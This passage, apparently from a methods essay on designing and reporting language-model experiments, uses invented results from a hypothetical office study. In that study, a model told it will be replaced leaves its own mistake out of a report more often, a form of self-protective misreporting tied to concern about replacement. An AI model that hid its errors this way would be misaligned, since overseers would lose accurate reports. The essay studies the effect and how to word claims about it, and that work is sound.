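direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The term that links them, E[Y(1, M(0))], is the omission rate if the model received the replacement notice but stated concern only where it would have done so under the calendar notice. Researchers cannot observe this rate because each run contains only one notice, so they have to estimate it from the runs in which the model happened to state concern and the runs in which it did not. The table gives invented results for the office.

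| Notice | Runs with stated concern | Omissions with concern | Omissions without concern | All omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 10% | 48% | 28% | 30% |
| Replacement | 60% | 50% | 30% | 42% |

Under either notice, the omission rate is 20 points higher in runs with concern. If concern causes that difference, the missing term is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 30% = 32%. The indirect effect is then 42 − 32 = 10 points and the direct effect is 32 − 30 = 2 points, so most of the 12-point effect would operate through concern.

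This calculation relies on the *no-confounding assumption* that, among runs with the same notice, no other factor influences both the stated concern and the omission, including other effects of the notice. Randomly assigning the notice makes the two groups of runs comparable, but not the runs with and without stated concern.

The assumption could easily be false. Suppose the model treats the week as a crisis in some runs and as routine in others. In exactly the crisis runs, it states concern and also writes a defensive report, but the statement does not influence the report. The table would look the same, but the true indirect effect through the statement would be zero. More frames would not reveal the error, because the same two styles of run could produce the same table in a hospital or a school.

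### What a stated reason is worth

Even without a confounder, a model's account of its reasons may be wrong. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' stated preferences predict what they do in separate conversations. Five leading models, which the paper does not name, compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients (2,556 pairs) and chose the one in each pair with the more positive impact on the world. The researchers then used the resulting rankings to predict four kinds of behaviour.

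| Behaviour | Relation to the stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should donate to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusals to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on 9,427 reading questions, where a correct answer would earn the recipient a donation | Higher for preferred recipients in two models; no relation that met the registered threshold in the other three |
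| Success at multi-step research and security tasks with the same incentive | No detectable difference in any model |

For the reading task, the team had registered a scale for how far a result generalises across models. An effect in fewer than two models would count as no evidence, in two as weak, in three as moderate, and in four or more as strong. The effect appeared in two models, so the evidence was weak, and the effects were small. In one of the two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred.

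The high correlations for advice are weaker evidence than they seem. One prompt asks which recipient does the most good and the other asks which one the user should support, so a model that gave helpful advice would answer both the same way even if it had no preference of its own. The null result on multi-step tasks is also weak evidence, because the team could test only ten recipients per model and acknowledges it might have missed small effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) does report that models' persistence in such a task depended on who would receive the donation.

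The refusals in the reading task show why a stated reason is poor evidence of a cause. The competition and the questions were the same for every recipient, yet one model cited cheating more often when it refused to help a less-preferred recipient. Whether help amounts to cheating does not depend on who gets the money, so cheating can't be the whole reason. Slama and colleagues point out this mismatch, say that their correlations do not establish causation, and suggest experiments that change the preference itself.

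Held-out questions of the same type as the original ones can confirm that a mediator is stable, but they can't test whether it affects anything else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The paper still reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference questions than in strategic games.

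Some of these gaps may come from poor measurement. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* criticizes earlier comparisons for using broad personality traits, which predict specific acts only weakly even in people, and for measuring them in separate conversations. It also tests questions about the intention to perform the specific act. The office researchers could ask about concern over this particular replacement in the same conversation as the report. But asking might change the report, so they would also need some runs without the question.

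### Internal measurements have the same weakness

Researchers who distrust stated reasons can look for a mediator among a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An activation that predicts a behaviour may not cause it, as Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* Earlier work had identified neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the relevant layers, whose activity predicts when a model will give a false answer. Vaddi and Vaddi asked whether neurons chosen in one domain also predict false answers in others.

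They used five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They trained a classifier in each domain to predict wrong answers from neuron activity, and tested it on all six. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a *transfer gap* of 0.220. Only the law and science classifiers worked fairly well on each other's domain, at 0.698 and 0.722.

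Models gave wrong answers in every domain, but the proposed internal signature mostly did not recur. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons. That may be right, but the tasks also differed between domains. One task was to identify the sentiment of financial phrases and another was to find security flaws in code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The classifiers may therefore have learned features of the task. Retraining a classifier on the same domain with another random seed also changed which neurons it selected. On average, two such sets shared only 46.7% of all the neurons in either. Some of the difference between the neurons selected for law and finance is therefore to be expected from the method itself.

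Vaddi and Vaddi tested causation more directly by setting the chosen neurons to zero in three of the models while each answered 200 new questions per domain. The rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.316). Amplifying the neurons had no significant effect either. The neurons are useful for prediction within a domain, but there is no evidence that they cause the errors. The errors could still come from activity spread over many more neurons.

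### Changing the mediator directly

Setting the mediator is more informative than waiting for it to vary. Armstrong (2026) did this in *Written Once, Read Differently*, a study of how a model's own earlier answer affects its next one. He wrote 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. In each conversation, he inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured how the log-odds of "Yes" changed for the second. Since the two versions of a conversation differed in only one token, the inserted answer must have caused any difference in the log-odds.

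Armstrong then looked for the internal step. For each question, he subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" to get a direction in activation space. He averaged these directions into one per model and removed the variation along it during processing. This left at most 17% of the effect in each of 22 models. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of the effect in the 19 models trained to follow instructions, so the result did not come simply from interfering with the activations. Armstrong also chose the direction using half of the subjects and tested it on the other half.

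Despite the success on new subjects, part of the mechanism was unstable. The attention heads, the components that respond to the direction, varied between models and even between framings of one model. The main framing asked the model to answer as a member of the public in an opinion survey, and another presented it as a helpful assistant. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the heads' contributions. The first step of a pathway can therefore stay the same in a new frame while the next step changes, so researchers who test an internal mediator should repeat the intervention in every secondary frame.

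Interventions also have side effects. A version of Armstrong's method that left the first token alone barely affected general language performance in 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models. But it changed the answers that two models gave to questions asked on their own, so in those two it did more than cut the link between one answer and the next.

The office researchers can intervene in the same way if the model's provider lets them write part of its reasoning. Before the report, they insert a sentence of concern in half the runs with each notice and a neutral sentence of similar length in the other half. They assign the sentences at random, so earlier differences between runs can't confound the comparison. If stated concern causes the omissions in the invented table, the sentence of concern should increase omissions by about 20 points, but if crisis runs produce both the concern and the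 omissions, it should add nothing.

A positive result would show that a sentence stating concern can cause omissions, though the sentence might work only as a hint. Getting the same result with several differently worded sentences would make that explanation less likely. If the sentence has no effect on omissions, the plan's pathway claim would fail, because it is about stated concern. The model may still have an internal state that resembles concern and leads to omissions without any statement, but that claim would need a test of the model's internals.

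### Controls that could have shown the explanation wrong

Another kind of test changes the manipulation instead of the mediator. An *active control* resembles the treatment in every respect except the one thought to matter. If the control produces the same effect as the treatment, that is evidence against the proposed explanation.

*Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) discusses such a result. In an earlier study, Jehu-Appiah had found that models reasoned differently when he banned the verb "to be". He attributed this to cognitive restructuring, the idea that a model without the verb has to spell out relations it would otherwise leave unstated. But he had compared the ban only with an ordinary prompt. The ban also made the prompt longer, forced the model to monitor its wording, and required roundabout phrases, and any of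 these could have produced the effect.

In the new experiment, he put 130 reasoning questions to six models four times under each of five conditions, for a planned total of 15,600 trials. After he removed duplicates, unreadable answers, second attempts and replies that broke a ban, 11,919 remained. He committed his predictions to his own repository before scoring any answers. His critical prediction was that banning filler words such as "very" and "just" would have no effect, because these words play no part in logic.

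| Condition | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 83.0% | |
| Ban on "to be" | 86.7% | 3.7 points |
| Advice to check assumptions and consider alternatives | 87.2% | 4.2 points |
| Ban on "to have" | 88.4% | 5.4 points |
| Ban on filler words | 89.7% | 6.7 points |

The ban that should have had no effect gave the largest gain. Without that ban in the study, the old explanation would have looked well supported, because the ban on "to be" improved overall accuracy and its effects went in the predicted direction on five of seven task types, although guessing the directions would do at least that well 23% of the time. Replies under all three bans were shorter than under the ordinary prompt, so extra room for reasoning does not explain the gains.

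The order of the conditions is less certain. Jehu-Appiah emphasises that the gains shrink as the bans go deeper into the logic of language. But if each model counts equally, the published rates average 84.1% for the ban on "to be" and 82.6% for the advice, which reverses their order. The ban on "to be" was the only condition in which the program asked for a new reply after a violation. The main analysis left out those second attempts, so it covers only the questions that the model answered within the rules the first time. The filler ban still comes first under either weighting, which is enough to undermine the old explanation. All three bans lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, so the benefit did not extend to every model.

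Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any ban helps by pushing a model away from its habitual phrases. He acknowledges that he formed this idea after seeing the results, but it predicts little or no benefit in tasks such as factual recall and translation, where fluent habits already lead to correct answers.

### Predictions to lock for the secondary frames

The researchers can use the same approach in the office plan, because the three earlier explanations (concern, a shortened handover report and distraction) predict different results when the notice is varied. The table shows invented predictions that they could lock for every secondary frame.

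| Variation | Concern | Handover | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new manager takes over on Monday, and the assistant stays | No increase | Increase | No increase |
| A flood closes the ground floor on Monday | No increase | No increase | Increase |
| The replacement notice, with a colleague's equally serious mistake as the outcome | No increase | Increase | Increase |
| The replacement notice, with a neutral sentence in place of stated concern | Smaller increase | Same increase | Same increase |

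The colleague's mistake is particularly useful because it can appear in the same correspondence as the model's own, so it needs no extra runs. If the model leaves out both mistakes more often, it is probably just writing a shorter or less careful report. If it leaves out only its own more often, neither brevity nor carelessness explains the result well, though a wish to appear competent might.

Testing a prediction that an effect will vanish requires the equivalence test described earlier for comparing frames. With 2,000 runs per notice and a margin of 5 points, the observed difference must lie within 2.4 points of zero to pass. If the true effect is zero, this happens about 87% of the time. Testing the manager and the flood in five frames takes ten tests, and if these were independent, all ten would pass only about a quarter of the time, even with no true effects. Locking a prediction about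 the average over the frames is therefore more sensible than requiring success in each frame.

An effect can also be absent for reasons unrelated to the theory. In a frame where the model reports every mistake, neither the flood notice nor the replacement notice will produce omissions, so the prediction is informative only in frames where the replacement notice has an effect. The plan should also specify how human readers will check, before the texts are given to any model, that the flood notice sounds as alarming as the replacement notice.

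If every prediction in the concern column comes true, the concern explanation will have passed tests that the handover and distraction explanations failed, in frames that nobody could adjust to suit it. An untested explanation might still predict the same pattern.

### A plan that limits its own conclusions

Sion faced a similar chain of claims in the study where he opened the sealed test set once. He asked whether a language model represents the consequences of an option it does not choose. A model might have such a representation without having worked through the option, and the representation might not influence its choice. His framework therefore lists four tests and the strongest conclusion a researcher can draw from each.

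| Test | What the researcher does | Permissible inference |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes what follows from the unchosen option and keeps the choice and other features as constant as possible | The internal signal tracks the alternative in this comparison |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compares the signal with simpler ways of working out the answer | The simpler methods tested do not explain the signal |
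| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task requires and measures internal changes | The evidence is compatible with a particular mechanism |
| Causal intervention | Disturbs the proposed representation and measures the predicted effects | The representation contributes to the behaviour, provided that the intervention affected nothing else relevant |

In the experiment, Gemma-4-31B-it chose between two paths through a network described in text. Just before the model answered, a *probe*, a small program trained on the model's activations, predicted the second stop on the path the model was about to reject. The probe succeeded on a pair of related networks only if it was right about both. It succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs in the sealed test set, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

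The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, and it beat one. Because the first hypothesis failed, Sion did not evaluate a later level of the plan, which would have tested whether a probe could recover the order of the whole rejected path and handle renamed or reordered descriptions. He also lists the hypotheses about computation and causal influence as not tested, which is more accurate than counting them as further failures.

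His later exploratory work showed that even the hypothesis's failure was weak evidence about the model. The probe could not reliably identify names printed in the prompt, so it might have missed an existing representation. An improved probe reached 0.688 on development data, but a rule that identified the stop on the chosen path and picked the other candidate reached 0.818. The improved probe's success therefore did not show that the model represented the rejected path separately. After Sion redesigned the networks to block this shortcut, the probe's accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing (p = 0.18). This time the probe had passed two checks on information about the chosen path, at 0.886 and 0.756, so the null result was more informative, though still exploratory.

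The office plan could include a table like Sion's for the replacement notice. If concern and omissions both rose in all five secondary frames, researchers could infer that the two changes generalise together. They could infer that concern causes the omissions only if the inserted sentences also worked in those frames. If the provider does not let researchers write into the model's reasoning, the row for the causal claim stays "not tested", even if concern and omissions rise in every frame.

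## Reporting the results and wording the claim

Readers can judge a label such as "not tested" only if the paper also reports what the researchers planned and what they ran. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a guideline for trials of social and psychological interventions, asks authors to discuss how many outcomes they analysed and whether the intervention went ahead as planned. It also asks them to explain how any statement about generalisability relates to the trial's design. The checklist below applies the same idea to held-out frames.

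### What the paper has to show

The last column contains invented entries for the replacement notice.

| Item | What the paper reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locked record | Its location and date, who vouches for the date, and every amendment | Public registry, 2 March; no amendments |
| Pilot history | Every version the researchers tried, on which models, and how they chose one | Twenty notices in the office, 4,000 calls; they kept the one with the largest effect |
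| Everything opened | Each frame, wording and model, with the date of its first call | Office on 9 March; five secondary frames on 16 March; one model |
| Planned and run | Both numbers, for every condition | 24,000 calls planned after the pilot, 24,000 completed |
| Failures and invalid replies | Refusals, retries, truncated replies and unreadable verdicts, by condition | 31 truncated reports with the replacement notice, 28 with the calendar notice |
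| Verdicts | The result of every registered prediction | Office supported; three secondary frames supported, two not |
| Deviations | What changed, why, and the result with and without the change | One late log entry; no result changed |
| Later analyses | Everything the researchers tried after opening, including what led nowhere | Six analyses, all in an appendix |

Invalid replies need a separate count for each condition because a broken output can look like a success. In *Specification Before Generation*, five models wrote code with and without a 267-word preamble of rules, and nine programs searched the code for particular defects. The data set had all 500 planned outputs, but the author discovered after publishing it that 16 of them broke off in the middle of a statement. Of those 16, 14 came from prompts with the preamble. Some of the programs couldn't parse the incomplete code and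 so recorded no defects, which favoured the preamble. However, leaving out the affected pairs raised the average benefit for Claude from 0.68 to 0.84 defects per task, and every conclusion stayed the same.

The office experiment is open to the same error. A report that breaks off before it mentions the delivery date would count as an omission. If the replacement notice made the model reason for longer and run out of tokens more often, truncation alone could produce an effect.

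### Passed, failed and unscoreable

Li and Sreedhar (2026) publish a ledger of every prediction they registered for *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained small language models and studied grammatical rules that a model learns and then loses during the same training run, such as following "Sue" with "she". Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, so 65% of the scoreable predictions passed but only 52% of the total. Readers need both figures because a team could raise the first by declaring its failures unscoreable.

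Li and Sreedhar prevented this by fixing the conditions for a valid test in advance. In one experiment, they edited the training text to weaken the evidence for the pronoun rule, and required that unrelated grammatical abilities survive the edit. At one of three strengths, the edit damaged two of those abilities in two of the three training runs, so they recorded their prediction as unscoreable even though the pronoun rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. They recorded another prediction as failed because it missed its threshold by 0.008.

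One failed prediction became half of their main finding. They expected that adding evidence for the rule to a text collection where models lose it would bring the rule back. It did not in any valid run, even with three times the density of evidence found in a collection where the rule survives. They conclude that removing evidence destroys a rule but adding evidence does not restore it. The ledger makes the failed prediction more credible because it shows that they had hoped for the opposite result and so had no motive to look for a failure.

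Li and Sreedhar claim more in their abstract than their ledger supports. They write that one statistic, how often the training text supports a rule, predicts which rules survive. Their four predictions about survival in the two text collections passed. But two other registered predictions, which ranked rules by the ratio of supporting to competing evidence, failed, possibly because their program undercounted the evidence in web text. They also leave open where the boundary between survival and loss lies, but do not mention this in the abstract.

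### Deciding in advance how to report bad news

*Specification Before Generation* promised to publish the answers to its three registered questions before any other result, and any of those answers could have counted against the preamble. The plan also fixed some of the wording. If the preamble reduced the defects that the study's own programs looked for, but not those found by an independent security scanner, the paper would claim only greater exactness, and a public errata page would correct the stronger phrasing of an earlier book.

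The promise was never tested, because all three answers were favourable. Across 250 pairs of outputs, the defects fell from 148 to 23, and the scanner's more serious warnings from 53 to 11. But the author's conclusion that the preamble "does not hurt" goes further than the study showed. The study did not test whether the code worked, as the author acknowledges, and in five pairs the code written with the preamble had more defects. The registered questions covered defects by model and by type of task, so registering them did not limit what the author could claim about harm in general.

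A small project can report its failures with much simpler tools. In a forum post, one researcher describes committing predictions to a public code repository before training small neural networks. The hypothesis was that a network keeps only the information it needs to predict the next token. Contrary to this hypothesis, a network trained on routes through mazes kept information about the starting cell. The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for information that a network merely copies forward, and locked two new predictions for a network trained on web-server logs. One succeeded and the other failed. The researcher counts two advance successes for the copying idea, but the maze result had suggested that idea, so only the web-server result tested it.

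### What "no effect on the inference" should mean

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) lists each deviation in a table, with the registered procedure, the actual procedure, the reason for the change and its effect on the inference. Powdthavee suspected that languages carry traces of how well their speakers' institutions work, so he asked six models in nine languages to rate acts such as paying a corrupt official. Some scenarios stated that an institution had failed, others left this open, and control scenarios involved only private dilemmas.

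Most of the changes in the table's eight rows are minor, such as a renamed column in the output, but the last is more serious. Powdthavee had registered a correction for multiple tests across his first three hypotheses but did not apply it. He lists the effect on the inference as "None", on the grounds that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, also support the significant results.

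This is doubtful. The main tests of the three hypotheses gave p-values of 0.086, 0.206 and 0.036. Under Holm's procedure, the smallest of three p-values has to be below 0.0167, so none would count as significant. The correction Powdthavee registered can be more lenient when tests are related, so the 0.036 result might have stayed significant, but nobody can tell without running it. The Bayes factor for that result was 1.7, which is very weak evidence. An author who wants to write "none" in such a table should run the analysis both ways and report both results.

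The 0.086 is the result for Powdthavee's primary prediction, that ratings would differ more between languages when the scenario left open whether the institution had failed than when it stated the failure. That prediction missed its threshold, but a secondary comparison, between the open scenarios and the private dilemmas, succeeded (p = 0.007). Powdthavee reports the primary failure in the results and lists it first among the limitations. In the abstract, however, he mentions the successful comparison and adds that explicit framing "again attenuated these effects". The primary test had failed to establish that claim for the differences between languages.

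### The strongest sentence a result allows

Many readers see only the title and abstract, so the wording there needs as much care as the record behind it. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* distinguishes two ways of claiming too much. Researchers may draw a conclusion about all smokers from a study of 100 American smokers, or they may describe the sample itself too broadly, such as by calling a group of American men simply "smokers". In the office study, the first mistake would be to draw a conclusion about "language models", and the second would be to write that the team tested "workplace assistants" when it tested one model in a few invented jobs.

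The table gives the strongest acceptable sentence for each of five results. A row applies only if the results above it also succeeded and every frame in the row passed its registered test.

| Result | Strongest sentence | Overstatement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary frame only | "On this model version, one replacement notice raised the share of reports that left out the model's mistake by 12 points in an office frame." | "AI models hide their mistakes when they face replacement." | The test covered one model, notice and frame, and an omission does not show an intention to hide. |
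| Some secondary frames as well | "Newly written notices raised omissions by more than 5 points in three of five held-out frames." The sentence should name all five. | "The effect generalises across workplaces." | The other two frames did not pass. |
| All secondary frames | "The notices raised omissions by more than 5 points in the office and in all five held-out frames." | "Replacement notices raise omissions in any workplace." | The researchers chose the frames, and the interval for a new frame is wider than the one for the average. |
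| A new model as well | "The effect also appeared in all six frames on a model released after registration." | "Language models leave out mistakes after replacement notices." | Two models are not a sample of all models, and later training could remove the effect. |
| The mediator as well | "The notices raised stated concern, and inserting a statement of concern raised omissions in all six frames." | "Models leave out mistakes because they fear replacement." | The intervention changed a written statement. It did not test for fear or exclude other pathways. |

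A report that uses a sentence from a lower row still has to be specific about the rows above it. If the team tests the mediator only in the office, the last sentence has to name the office.

### Three frames out of five

The invented results from the earlier sections are mixed, and an honest abstract could read:

> In a registered test in an office frame, a replacement notice raised the share of reports that omitted the model's mistake by 12 percentage points. Newly written notices raised it by more than 5 points and passed the registered test in three of five held-out frames (a travel desk, a school timetable and a warehouse). The effects in the other two, software maintenance (8.4 points) and a hospital rota (3.0 points), did not pass.

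It would be wrong to add that the notice has no effect in the hospital, because the 95% interval there runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, which includes both no effect and an effect slightly larger than the smallest one of interest. It would also be wrong to describe the two unsuccessful frames as alike. The software frame failed only because of the correction for multiple tests, and its estimate is close to the warehouse's. If the true effect were 10 points in every frame, a frame tested at the 1% level would still fail about 28% of the time. The hospital's estimate, however, is 8 points below the travel desk's, or 3.6 standard errors of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

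The abstract should not turn successes in three out of five frames into a percentage of workplaces. Even if the five frames were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 95%. The estimated effects are more informative than the count, so the paper should show all of them with their intervals, preferably in one figure that includes the office frame.

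Researchers will also want to explain the pattern, for instance by suggesting that the notice affects only minor mistakes. This explanation can go in the discussion as a hypothesis, but in the abstract it would look like a registered result.

### Stating where the claim should hold

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose that every primary research article in psychology state and justify the populations to which its findings should apply. These include populations of materials and procedures as well as people, and they also ask about the historical period. While a methods section describes where the sample came from, the added statement explains what wider group it represents, which features a replication has to keep, and which ones the authors believe are irrelevant. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want authors to treat a claim of generality as not yet supported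 if it rests on theory alone.

Simons and his co-authors illustrate the proposal with a study of bridge players, who expected to do better than they did but remembered their past scores accurately. They would expect the same among people who regularly play other games of skill against the same opponents, but add that the pattern might hold only for games that also involve luck. Both claims are specific enough for another researcher to test.

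SPSP's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* show that the idea has spread among social psychologists. The SPSP recommendations put much of their emphasis on the characteristics of human samples, such as nationality and social status. For an experiment on a language model, the corresponding items are the model version, the frames, the wordings, the settings and the judge. A statement for the replacement notice might read:

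The target population is AI assistants that do routine work for an organisation, can make a mistake that leaves a record, and report to a person. The evidence comes from one model version, six invented frames, one temperature and one judge. It includes nothing about assistants that can use tools, or about mistakes outside paid work. A direct replication should keep the notice, the model's own mistake and the request for a report, but may change the workplace, the names and the wording.

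Simons and his co-authors recommend closing with a standard sentence saying that the authors have no reason to think anything else matters. FORRT's glossary entry *Constraints on Generality (COG)* similarly treats any unlisted condition as irrelevant to whether the effect replicates. This is a risky default for language models. Bose's framing effect depended on whether the prompt named the experiment, and Messing's safety scores depended heavily on the choice of judge. Researchers who know such results do have reason to suspect other features, so they should call those features "untested" instead.

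### Limits fixed in advance and limits learned from failure

The timing of the statement matters as much as its content. Gelman remarks in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* that authors often seem to remember the conditions on their findings only after someone fails to replicate them. Simons and his co-authors argue in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) that it is often impossible to settle whether a failed replication was a faithful copy of the original, because people can interpret any difference in procedure flexibly afterwards.

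Researchers using held-out frames can avoid this problem by defining the target population in the locked plan. The hospital rota belongs to the population in the statement above, so its weak result counts against the claim. A null result from a frame in which a model teaches a child at home would fall outside that population and would only show where the effect stops. If the population were not fixed in advance, the researchers could also treat the hospital result as a limit on the effect instead of evidence against the claim.

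Choosing the population in advance is difficult because researchers learn the right one largely from failures. Before the first experiment, nobody knows whether the seriousness of the mistake matters, and a plan that assumes an answer may define the population wrongly. A cautious team could limit its claim to offices so that no hospital result could count against it, but the finding would then be of little use to a hospital.

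Narrowing the claim after seeing the results is a form of selection, even though it looks modest. Five frames differ in many ways, such as whether the manager is friendly, whether the mistake involves a number, or whether the notice comes early in the prompt. Suppose the researchers consider twenty such yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent in any frame. A given feature has a 2/32, or 1 in 16, chance of separating the three successes exactly from the two failures. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%, so the researchers would probably find a neat boundary even if the features had nothing to do with the effect.

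Researchers can make both kinds of statement in the same paper if they keep them apart. They leave the registered population unchanged and report the frames that failed. They then propose the narrower population, state how many features they considered, and register that population for the next study.

### Whether strict labels undervalue exploratory findings

Some researchers will object that these labels lead readers to discount the most interesting results. An unexpected pattern is often worth more than a confirmed prediction that nobody doubted, but a journal or reader may take "exploratory" to mean "unreliable". The guidelines in *Impression management in sex and gender neuroscience research reporting* come close to this reading when they tell authors to identify clearly "the lower levels of credibility in exploratory studies". If the label lowers a paper's chances of publication, researchers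 have a reason to explore less or to present their exploratory findings as predictions.

The objection is right that a label is a poor substitute for evidence. A pattern with a p-value of one in a million would survive a correction for a thousand attempts, while a registered result at p = 0.04 may be a fluke. Researchers can treat exploratory work fairly by reporting how many analyses they tried and how large the effect was, and by putting an important finding in the abstract, labelled as exploratory. Without the label, readers can't tell which correction to apply. Strong statistics also don't show whether a pattern found in five frames will appear in a sixth.

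Li and Sreedhar set a good example in how they handle an idea that came out of their failed rankings. When they counted the evidence with a simpler method, the two gender rules that had collapsed in web text were the only ones with less supporting than competing evidence. They describe this pattern but do not claim it as a result. They plan to test it once, on 18 further models that they have already trained with new random seeds but nobody has evaluated. Those models learned from the same two text collections, so the test can show whether the pattern was luck in the first training runs. Testing whether it holds for other rules would require rules that played no part in suggesting it.
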